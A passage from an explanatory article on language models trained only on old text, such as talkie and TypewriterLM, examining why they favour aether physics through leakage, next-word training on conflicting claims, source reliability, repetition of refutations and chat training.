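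The best figures for vintage models come from HISTORY-EVENT, the set of Wikipedia events on which Luo and colleagues measured surprisingness. Talkie's base model averages 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. Over 100 bytes the difference is about 47 bits, so the model gives the description of a later event a probability about 100 trillion times lower than that of an earlier event of the same length. TypewriterLM's average rises from 1.24 to 1.60.

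Neither average shows whether a model knows its last decade as well as earlier ones, which is what matters for the aether.

A Chinese model gives the clearest picture of what happens just before a cutoff. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained it on books written before 1840 and tested it on year-by-year histories compiled by later scholars. Because some passages are harder for any model to predict, Liu divided the surprisingness of each decade's text to this model by its surprisingness to a modern one. The ratio was already rising in the decades before the cutoff, from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, and it reached 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. Liu puts the real limit of the model's coverage nearer 1820, because the court chronicles that make up most of its text for the period end there. Officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856.

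The fullest record of a period often appears after it is over. The model also had trouble with courtesy names, the second names that educated Chinese took as adults. It picked the right name from four options 82% of the time for people who had died before 1800, but only 43% of the time for forty people born between 1760 and 1800. Biographers had usually written about these forty later. The same delay probably affects talkie's physics. Its corpus includes arguments over relativity from the 1910s and 1920s, but none of the textbooks and encyclopedias from the 1930s and 1940s that treated relativity as settled.

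In another of Liu's experiments, a small amount of later text made a large difference, which makes scarcity look less important. Liu trained two smaller models that differed only in their training text. One used the 1840 corpus, and the other used the same corpus plus 2.7% more text, mostly later court records. The first model's ratio was 33% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while the second's was only 16% higher. The two models began to differ in the 1820s, exactly where the added records start. However, these records were unusually useful because they were close to the sources of the test histories. No large body of text conflicted with them either, whereas Talkie's few relativity books were far outnumbered by aether books.

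A model may not have a single effective cutoff. Luo and colleagues asked a chat version of TypewriterLM to define nine words whose meanings had changed during the Industrial Revolution. It described a train as cars drawn by a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and its definition of "match" left out the kind that lights a fire. The answers came from different parts of its two centuries of text. Each is only one answer to one question, and railway passengers in 1913 still knew what a horse-drawn coach was, but the answers resemble talkie's mixture of current worries about Yugoslavia and outdated steamships.

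Including a date in the question helps only somewhat. Underwood and colleagues report an average dating error of 30.2 years for talkie's base model and 12.6 for the chat version, on a benchmark whose questions specify the period. These averages don't show whether the answers were too old or too new, but the base model's error is longer than the time between Einstein's paper and talkie's cutoff.

### Leakage

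Text from after the cutoff can enter a corpus when the catalogue misdates a modern book or an old book comes with a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues found that journals were another source. TypewriterLM gave 1918 when asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, five years after its cutoff. They traced the answer to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a House of Representatives journal that the catalogue dated to 1789.

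The talkie team filtered its corpus with a program that searched for anachronistic phrases, but Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released version has learned that Germany was divided after the Second World War. On HISTORY-EVENT, however, its chat version showed some real knowledge of only 0.9% of the 1,025 events after 1930, and it never gave the correct year.

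Automatic filters also raise false alarms. In the Polish corpus, one encyclopedia seemed to mention the year 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289. A text from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan was due to be paid off that year.

Later text that leaked into talkie's training data can't explain its defence of the aether, but doesn't correct it either. Liu's first attempt at the 1840 corpus dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The rule treated authors' surnames as ancient dynasties, so it let in twentieth-century books and left out most text from after 1644. The resulting model could name an emperor's reign that began in 1851, although its corpus barely covered the two centuries before that. Talkie can refer to the United Nations and still give an 1880s answer about light, because the leaked books were about other subjects.

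### Models with other cutoffs

If old text causes models to defend the aether, models with later cutoffs should do so less often. Several models now exist with cutoffs before or after 1905. Michael Hla made GPT-1900, which he has also tested on physics problems, and GPT-1905, whose training text stops just before Einstein's 1905 paper. According to its model card, GPT-1905 was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers and has learned Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. The card's sample code prompts the model with "The luminiferous aether", but the card doesn't show the output.

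Luo and colleagues have compared some of these models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
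| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |

Vintage models with later cutoffs score higher, but they are also larger, and larger models usually do better on such tests. GPT-2 XL has less than a quarter of TypewriterLM's parameters but beats it on the easier questions, so the training text must matter too. A school science test is also weak evidence of what a model knows about relativity. No published comparison seems to have asked models with different cutoffs the same questions about the aether.

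Ranke-4B would be the best family of models to test. Its models all have 4 billion parameters, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and their makers used 80 billion tokens of text. If the amount of printed text had grown by 2% a year from 1801, text from after 1905 would make up 16% of the corpus that ends in 1913 and 59% of the one that ends in 1946. If models give aether answers mainly because their training text is old, those answers should become steadily rarer as the cutoff gets later.

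Liu's method would allow a more direct test. Someone could train two copies of a small model on the same text up to 1930, with a few hundred extra physics books from the 1920s for one of them, and ask both how light crosses empty space. Liu trained each small model in about four hours on a single chip, so finding enough well-scanned books would probably take longer than the training.

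## How next-word training treats conflicting claims

If four out of five physics books in a corpus assume the aether, a reader might still side with the fifth, perhaps because it is newer or its author is better informed. Whether a language model can do the same depends on its pretraining objective.

### The training loss

The training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty called the loss, which is surprisingness counted per token instead of per byte. Over a corpus of n tokens it is

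L = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens).

The technical name for this average is cross-entropy.

Suppose many passages in the corpus lead up to the same point, such as "Light crosses empty space by means of", and a fraction q of them go on to name the aether. If the model gives the aether a probability p, and all other continuations count as one, its average loss at that point is

L(p) = −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p).

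This curve is lowest where q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is true only when p = q. A model therefore minimizes its loss by naming the aether exactly as often as its corpus does. If 81% of the passages name the aether, a model that assigns it a probability of 81% has an average loss of 0.70 bits. The loss rises to 1.27 bits for a model that assigns it 99%. A model that favours relativity and assigns the aether only 5% has a loss of 3.5 bits, so further training on the same text would raise that probability.

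Individual training updates also move p, the model's probability for the aether, toward q, the share of passages that name it, on average. The model computes its probabilities from scores it gives to every possible token. A passage that names the aether raises the aether's score in proportion to 1 − p, and a passage that names something else lowers it in proportion to p. These changes cancel on average when q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, which simplifies to p = q.

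Next-word training doesn't take into account whether a passage is true or when it was written, so a superseded claim counts as much as the claim that replaced it. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of how often models repeat human errors, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text.

Pretraining rarely lets a language model compare conflicting claims side by side, as a physicist could compare Maxwell's article on the aether with Einstein's paper and ask which was right. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that models often don't see several documents at once in training, let alone several on the same subject. Training compares each passage only with the model's current predictions before moving on to the next.

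Real models only approximate p = q. Exact wordings seldom recur, so a model has to generalise from similar passages, and it has too few parameters to fit everything. Still, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the corpus strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, and that this relationship emerges early in training.

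### A mixture of periods

The loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions in each context separately. A passage with the vocabulary of the 1880s is more likely to continue with the aether than one that has just mentioned broadcasting, so a model that picks up such clues will predict both better. It may then have learned something like a set of period voices. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers who share common features, and reports evidence for this in both real models and an artificial set-up. Nobody has shown that talkie groups its writers by decade, but the idea leads to a useful formula:

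p(answer | question) = Σ p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z).

The sum runs over all periods z. The first factor is the weight that the question's wording gives to a period, and the second is how likely the answer is in text from that period.

The numbers in the example below are invented, but the weights for the plain question match an idealised corpus that grows by 2% a year. The last column is for a question framed in a particular period, such as a request to answer as a 1928 physics textbook would.

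| Period of the text | Passages that favour the aether | Weight, plain question | Weight, 1928 frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1905 | 95% | 58% | 5% |
| 1905–1919 | 80% | 21% | 15% |
| After 1919 | 45% | 21% | 80% |
| **Probability of an aether answer** | | **81%** | **53%** |

For the plain question, the sum is 0.58 × 0.95 + 0.21 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.45, or about 0.81. With the period frame, it is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.45, or about 0.53. If the corpus had the same spread of dates as the Harvard books, with only 3% of the text from after 1919, the sum for the plain question would be 0.91.

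The frame cuts the aether's lead from 62 points to 6, but a program that always picks the most likely answer would still choose the aether, so a user who saw only the chosen answers would conclude that the frame had no effect. To bring the aether below half, the frame would have to put more than 87% of the weight on text from after 1919, if the rest stayed divided between the two earlier periods as in the table.

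Many chat programs use a setting called temperature to exaggerate the differences between probabilities before picking an answer. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them so they add up to one, which turns 81% into 95% if a single token decides the answer. A chat model could therefore answer in favor of the aether almost every time, even though a fifth of its relevant training text contradicted that answer.

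The example also treats every alternative to the aether as one answer, although the alternatives compete with each other. A writer of the 1920s who rejected the aether might say that light needs no medium, that it is a disturbance in the electromagnetic field, or that space-time carries it. If the 55% of later passages that don't favour the aether were divided evenly among these three, each would have about 18%. The aether, with 45%, would then be the most likely answer even if the model drew only on text written from 1920 onwards.

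### Errors that agree with each other

Models do sometimes do better than counting. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. Krestnikov measured its actual share,

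share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(each wrong solution the generator could have written)).

Researchers more often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, but that makes a model look better than it is. If errors can take ten forms, a model that only counts how often each answer appears might give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct answer would be more probable in every comparison. On that kind of test, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model rated the correct solution more probable 87% of the time, but gave it only 59% of the probability.

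The next table gives the correct solution's share in larger models, on problems that were not in their training text.

| Wrong solutions in the training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule, applied every time | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Errors that depend on a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
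| None | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

The correct solution beats random errors by about six points. It has no advantage over a consistent false rule, even in a model seven times larger. In the third row, the last digit of a number in the problem selected the error from a list of ten, which is a pattern a model can learn, and the correct share fell below half. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the models had moved towards the false answers or had only become less sure of the true one. The correct solution still beat the specific error that the digit selected.

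One possible explanation comes from data compression. The loss is also the number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. A random error requires extra bits every time it occurs, whereas a model can store a consistent false rule once and reuse it. If this explanation is right, false rules that take more numbers to store should do worse against the correct rule. Krestnikov tested false rules that required up to 64 stored numbers and found that the longer ones did no worse than the shorter ones, so the explanation remains unproven. One exception to the main result was a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. It did worse than the correct solution, which scored 56% in the model with 86 million parameters.

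When the false answers were consistent, the model tended to prefer whichever answer was more frequent. With 40% correct solutions and 60% false ones, it preferred the false one in 72% of the problems, and with 20% correct and 80% false, it did so in 90%. Random errors had less influence. With four of them for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with its 20% share of the solutions.

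Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" in the altered text became "Japan", the models showed no preference for the true version. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from arithmetic and algebra. But the billion-parameter ones are fairly close in size to the smaller vintage models, and their treatment of consistent errors is directly relevant to the aether.

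### Aether physics was consistent

A reader could predict the next line of an 1890 optics textbook quite well from other optics textbooks of that year, because they used the same equations, described the same experiments and explained them the same way. Lorentz's completed theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so a model can't find an error in either theory by comparing their results.

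Victorian theorists disagreed about what the aether was made of and how it moved, and a model may well be less certain on those points. But they agreed that light needed it, and that is the claim the Bluesky user noticed. Relativity is also consistent, so a general preference for consistency would not favour either theory, though it might help relativity a little against its critics, who raised many unrelated objections.

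Frequency would then determine which system the model favours, as it did for the consistent false rule. Krestnikov's ratio of 20 to 80 is the closest match to the estimated balance of physics books in the Harvard collection, and at that ratio the less common system lost nine times out of ten. This is not a reliable forecast for talkie, because physics prose is much more varied than arithmetic exercises, but it does suggest that talkie would need something other than frequency to favour relativity.

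### Sources that proved reliable before

When claims conflict, a model might learn to give some sources more credit than others, as a physicist does, if those sources help it predict the rest of the corpus better.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns to rely more on a source that has been reliable. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of those names, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for its source. In the first stage, definitions from one source agreed with other training examples, such as a question and answer in which xyz was a queen, while definitions from the other source contradicted them. In the second stage, the model was trained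 on new definitions from both sources, with no other examples that confirmed or contradicted them. It later used the new definitions from the reliable source more, without being instructed to and although the loss in the second stage did not require it.

The researchers call this effect implicit meta-learning, because the model has learned which text to learn from. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size, so talkie is large enough to show it. But the effect was small and the data were artificial. The researchers also could not explain why, in one test, definitions with a new string did better than those from the reliable source.

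Another of their results is more worrying for relativity. When a source was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the source than on whether a definition agreed with the other examples. It absorbed a false definition from a good source more readily than a true one from a bad source. In the same way, a model could absorb false claims about the aether from a respected optics textbook that is right about lenses, prisms and the speed of light.

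In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied what makes a model treat a source as reliable. They wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions. After training, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 64% of comparisons, and gave correctly spelled text a higher probability than badly spelled text in 60%. In a separate series of models, larger models favored newspaper style over social media style more strongly.

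Li and colleagues then attributed the biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added unsourced biographies that agreed with one group or the other. When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. When most of the extra biographies agreed with one group, the model also preferred that group for people who had no extra biographies. This happened even when the groups differed only in whether a volume number was above or below 1,000. Li and colleagues also reversed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels by making the novels agree with nine tenths of the other text.

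The result with volume numbers shows that a model can learn to prefer text from one end of a numbered series, and a date is a similar kind of clue. But the model learned to prefer text that agreed with the majority, and in a corpus with more aether physics than relativity, the older books are the ones that agree with the majority about light. A model might still learn to prefer recent journals on other subjects, such as chemistry, and extend that preference to physics, but whether this happens in talkie is unknown. The preference for formal writing doesn't help much either, since a Victorian treatise on optics is as formal as a paper on relativity, and a model may treat scanning errors in both as bad spelling.

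Famous names seem to matter little. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents that supported false claims. The model accepted the claims to the same extent whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none. So Einstein's signature on an encyclopedia article probably gives it little extra weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition can also outweigh a model's view of a source when the conflicting claims are in the prompt, although further training reduced this effect.

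Developers could make sources easier for a model to tell apart. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. The address mainly groups documents from the same source, and a user can later add one to a prompt to steer the model. Putting a date before each passage of a scanned book might similarly group text by period. Most passages would otherwise carry no date, because the book's date is on its title page.

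### Both answers can survive in one model

Learning a second answer doesn't erase the first. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained several models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as their university. They then read a provisional prediction from each layer, or successive step, of the models' computation. Uncertainty fell through the middle layers in the same way whether or not the model had seen conflicting versions. In the last few layers of GPT-2 XL, it kept falling towards zero if the model had been trained without conflicts, but rose towards 1 bit, the uncertainty of an even choice between two answers, if it had been trained with them. Other prompts might therefore bring out the answer the model doesn't give by default.

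A model produces a less common answer more often when more text supports it. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 current models, without web access, 1,094 questions on which websites disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model gave both answers for 52% of the questions and only one for nearly all the rest.

Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each account in a collection of web pages. Where the more common account had more support, models' answers more often showed some knowledge of the subject but tended to give only that account. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the less common account went with a rise of 15 percentage points in answers that gave both. Nobody outside the companies knows what most of these models were trained on, so these counts are only a proxy for counts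 in the real training text.

Larger models did better. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions with both accounts rose from 2% in the model with 2 billion parameters to 32% in the one with 397 billion. But the share with only one account also rose, from 17% to 59%, because the larger model had learned something about many more subjects. A larger talkie would probably learn more about relativity but might still leave it out of an answer about light.

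### Why a refutation has to be in the text, and often

Physicists can abandon a theory by no longer writing about it. A model can't learn from this, because it trains only on text that was written. Fleming's 1902 book still raises the probability of "aether" after a phrase about what carries light, and his later book, which leaves the aether out, contains no passage that would lower it.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and then continued training on text that left out the countries concerned. The false answers did not fade, and in one experiment the number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after 2,048 further updates. Training on explicit true statements corrected the models, which then preferred the real capital in at least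 96% of direct comparisons.

A model also has to apply a refutation in the contexts where people ask the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the order of words in a definition made a large difference, and they relate this to earlier findings that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A sentence such as "Einstein abolished the ether" mainly teaches a model how to continue a sentence about Einstein. It may have little effect on the model's answer to a question that begins with light or radio waves and doesn't mention him.

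Even accurate articles can pass on the old idea through their vocabulary. Tian and Rizoiu studied a false story about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had inflated the number of suspects and described several kinds of legal action as arrests for arson. The researchers varied the number and the wording separately in the training text. When the text gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson", the models still wrote of arson arrests in 58% of their answers. When the text described the charges correctly, the models never wrote of arson arrests, even if the number was wrong. Mills's "ether waves" and Marshall's article on relativity in *Popular Science Monthly* could have a similar effect.

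Repetition is necessary because a single statement has little lasting effect. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier work in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining data and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Repetition also has diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model accepted false facts 8% of the time after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500.

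The much larger model in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues usually began to accept a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Claims that contradicted basic science required more text. Talkie's training data may well have included that much text on relativity. If a twentieth of the post-1905 English physics text in the Harvard collection dealt with relativity, that alone would come to about 13 million tokens.

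But the comparison makes relativity's position look stronger than it was. Slocum and colleagues trained their model on the new claim at the end, with no text for the old claim mixed in, and every document supported the new one. They found that it mattered far more whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly than whether they looked realistic. Talkie's relativity books were mixed with aether books throughout training, and many of the relativity books discussed the aether too.

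Modern training sets have a similar gap between errors and corrections. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined EU law, internet standards and retracted scientific papers. It notes that when a source keeps the text as first published, the correction is missing unless whoever collected the data added it. A collector with a 1930 cutoff could not have added many corrections about the aether.

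Enough repetition may also correct a model's answer without correcting the reasoning that depends on it. Tian and Rizoiu had a simple program guess a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of them. Models that first learned false capitals in place of the true ones, and were then taught the true ones, named the right capital when asked directly. But the program guessed correctly only 11% of the time using their answers, slightly worse than chance, compared with 88% for models that had the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones in training, which is closer to talkie's situation, the corrected models still scored 83%. A version of talkie with more relativity in its corpus might therefore reason fairly well about light, but testing this would require giving it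 problems to solve as well as asking whether the aether exists.

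## How prompts and chat training choose the period a model answers from

A model that has learned answers from several periods gives only one of them at a time. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) tested which period talkie's chat version answers from by default. He asked it "what year is it?" a hundred times, and the median answer was around 1860. When he asked who was president of the United States, one answer was Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Another was James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him, which fits the winter of 1860–61.

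The age of the training text doesn't fully explain a median of 1860. The dated Harvard books have a median year of about 1888, and the rest of talkie's corpus is probably more recent. Books seldom state the current year, so pretraining gives a model little practice at answering what year it is.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's "current year" in two ways. They asked the model directly, and they also gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more probable is the year the model's grammar implies. In 13 modern base models, this implied year differed from the real cutoff by only 0.85 years on average.

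The same base models answered the direct question poorly. After pretraining on text up to 2023, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, gave years that averaged 2016, each with a probability of only about 6%. After the first stage of chat training, it answered 2023 every time, with a probability of about 53%. That was the most common year in the chat-training data. A smaller version whose chat data contained no years answered 2021, with a much lower probability.

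Breen's question is direct, so the answers may reflect talkie's chat training more than its knowledge. Nobody seems to have tried the verb test on talkie. The test would probably give a date much closer to 1930, because authors write far more about past years than future ones, so "In 1890 there was" must be much more common in the corpus than "In 1890 there will be".

Breen also found that the wording of a request can change the period talkie writes from. When a request for a poem capitalized "Discoveries", talkie produced rhymes in the manner of Tennyson. More modern wording produced a poem that talkie attributed to the *New York Times*, and eighteenth-century wording produced a more traditional rhyme scheme. Attempts to go back further failed, probably because the corpus holds little text that old. These are single samples, but they make it plausible that the phrase "luminiferous aether"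 prompts an older answer than a question about how radio waves travel. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found a similar weakness in modern models, which often gave old information when an outdated passage accompanied the question, even if they had learned newer facts.

### How talkie learned to hold a conversation

Ready-made example conversations would bring modern facts and manners into a vintage model, so Levine and colleagues made their own in three steps.

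They began by extracting requests and replies from old books with a regular layout, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. An encyclopedia entry can serve as the reply to a question about its subject. The four books they picture are *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859), a parlour guide from about 1895, a letter-writing manual from 1900 and a book of practical recipes and formulas from 1914. They don't list the encyclopedias. If the 1911 *Britannica* was one of them, talkie may have been trained to answer a question about the aether with Larmor's article.

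The next step was preference training. The team made up requests of several kinds, such as summarising a document or answering a factual question, and let talkie write replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judged them. The method, direct preference optimisation, takes a better and a worse reply to the same request and reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))]).

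Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability that a fixed reference copy gives it. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from that copy, and the function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. On requests kept out of training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

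This procedure doesn't select for any particular year. A reply with the physics of 1880 can beat one with the physics of 1925 if it answers the request more neatly. Claude was also trained on text that accepts relativity, so it may have favoured replies that agreed with modern physics, but the team doesn't report checking for this.

In the last step, Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same company, held conversations with talkie. The team selected the good ones and trained talkie on them to improve its manners over several turns. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that modern judges influence the model. For example, the earlier 7-billion-parameter talkie wrote "listicles", or numbered lists, after preference training. The team hopes to use vintage base models as judges in future.

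Breen had tried an earlier talkie that was much worse at conversation, and he credits the etiquette manuals and similar books with the improvement. But he thinks they also gave the chat version late Victorian manners, even though the base model knows the 1920s "perfectly well". He names the *Beadle's* guide as an example. Its date is close to his median of 1860, but that is probably a coincidence, since the other three books in the picture were published 36 to 55 years later.

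### A stricter rule for TypewriterLM

Luo and colleagues tried harder to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's chat training. They built each reply from a passage printed before 1914 and accepted the reply only if all its words came from that passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The checking program allowed small differences in word endings and corrected scanning errors. Any number in the reply also had to appear in the passage.

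The rule covers the replies but not the requests. Claude Opus wrote the requests for a set of 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed. The team trained TypewriterLM's base model on these examples to write requests itself, then used it to produce a larger set of 287,860 pairs. They also added 30 longer dialogues to the small set. Half of these were parliamentary debates from 1853 to 1864, so the chat training itself includes some Victorian text.

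TypewriterLM's stricter training method may have lowered the quality of its answers. A modern judge preferred them to GPT-1900's in 46.5% of comparisons for the version trained on the small set and 42% for the other version. GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters as TypewriterLM, but it learned to chat from replies that modern models wrote freely.

In Luo and colleagues' test on historical events, chat training noticeably changed talkie's predictions, raising its average surprisingness before the cutoff from 1.14 bits per byte to 1.32. TypewriterLM's average hardly changed after one pass through the large set, going from 1.24 to 1.23. Fifteen passes through the small set raised it to 1.96, even though those replies followed the same word rule. The amount of repetition seems to matter at least as much as the vocabulary.

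The rule also doesn't make the model answer from 1913. A reply built from an 1820 book uses the vocabulary and science of 1820. If TypewriterLM learned to explain light from an 1880 optics textbook, the rule would keep Einstein's name out of that reply.

### Moving a modern model to another year

The earlier evidence that further training can change a model's period comes from modern models. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to collect 20,148 questions whose answers had changed at least four times between 2000 and 2023. They compared each model's answers with the correct ones for every year, scoring the word overlap from 0 to 100.

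Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored only 17.2 against the facts of 2022. The researchers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 5,000 questions for which it already had some chance of producing the 2022 answer. They left all dates out of these examples. The score for 2022 on new questions rose to 27.9, a 62% improvement. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to the prompt did almost as well, at 27.4.

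Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's store of facts. When Zhao and colleagues scored each answer against whichever year from 2000 to 2023 matched it best, the average was 55.9 before fine-tuning and 55.4 after. Fine-tuning changed which year's answer the model gave, out of those it had already learned. They also fine-tuned the model towards an earlier year, 2010, which raised its score for that year to as much as 2.8 times the original.

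One of their control experiments supports Breen's suggestion. They fine-tuned the model on Natural Questions, a collection of questions and answers not meant to change its date, and its best year became 2017. They think this is because much of the information in the collection was from around then. The etiquette manuals and encyclopedias could have moved talkie in the same way, without any instruction about what year to assume.

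The comparison with the aether is loose, though, because most of these questions were about facts that change at a known time, such as who holds an office. A model can learn to prefer the latest office holder it has read about, but no single date marks when physicists abandoned the aether, and respectable authors were still defending it in the 1920s.

Newer work shows that a model's period is harder to change consistently. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a system prompt with a new current year. The models then stated the new year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the verb test matched it for only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted dates made the verb test match in only one of eight models. A user who tells talkie that it is 1928 may therefore get the right year back but not the physics of 1928.

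Modern models also have the opposite problem of answering questions about the past with later information. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking a model when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to be held. The right answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021, the year to which the pandemic delayed them. Talkie can't make this mistake with events after 1930, unless later text leaked into its training data. But it can answer a question about 1880 with something from 1925, or the reverse.

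### Writing to a named date

The Chronologic benchmark shows how well talkie follows a date given in the prompt. Underwood and colleagues took its questions from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records and textbooks, and avoided famous authors whose words a modern model might have memorized. To check for memorization, they asked four modern models to restore obscure names to 60 passages from these texts, and none of the models restored any correctly.

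One question is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the point of view of a 1924 radio textbook. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, because nobody had such an antenna until the 1940s.

Talkie's base version did best of the seven open models on the ready-made answers. The researchers also let models write their own answers, which two Claude models compared with genuine period answers and with wrong ones. A separate program, trained to date text using 66,000 passages written between 1700 and the 2020s, estimated how old the language sounded. It can detect quite small differences. For instance, an 1888 medical textbook calls the beat of the heart's ventricles the "real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model wrote "primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960.

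The program isn't accurate enough to date a single answer reliably, so the researchers ranked each answer among genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of the requested date. If a model's style were perfect, its answers would be spread evenly over these ranks. The date fidelity score is

100 × (1 − (W − W₀)/(0.5 − W₀)),

where W measures how far the ranks are from an even spread, and W₀ is the value that genuine passages produce by chance. The score can't exceed 100, and it is 0 if every answer sounds later than all the genuine passages.

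| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing to a set subject and source | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity | Average dating error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 years late |
| talkie, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 years late |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 years late |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 years late |
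| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 years late |

The strongest modern models now beat talkie at sounding like a given year, even though most of their training text is recent. This ability is new. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. Its continuations still sounded like the twenty-first century, and giving it twenty example passages worked no better than giving it one. Text from a fine-tuned, smaller version of GPT-4o fooled the program they used to date passages, but not their expert readers. When asked to pick the one genuine passage out of four, these readers chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time.

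GPT-6 Astra needs only the description in the prompt, but it tends to exaggerate. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where they don't belong and make female characters too pious. A modern model asked to write like a 1928 physics textbook might likewise overdo the aether.

The period frame affects the content of a model's answers as well as their style. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong source descriptions, its scores fell by about 6 points for filling in text, 7 for knowledge and inference, and 14 for writing to a set subject and source. They didn't repeat this experiment with talkie, so how much a frame changes its answers is unknown.

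### Why talkie sounds late but answers 1860

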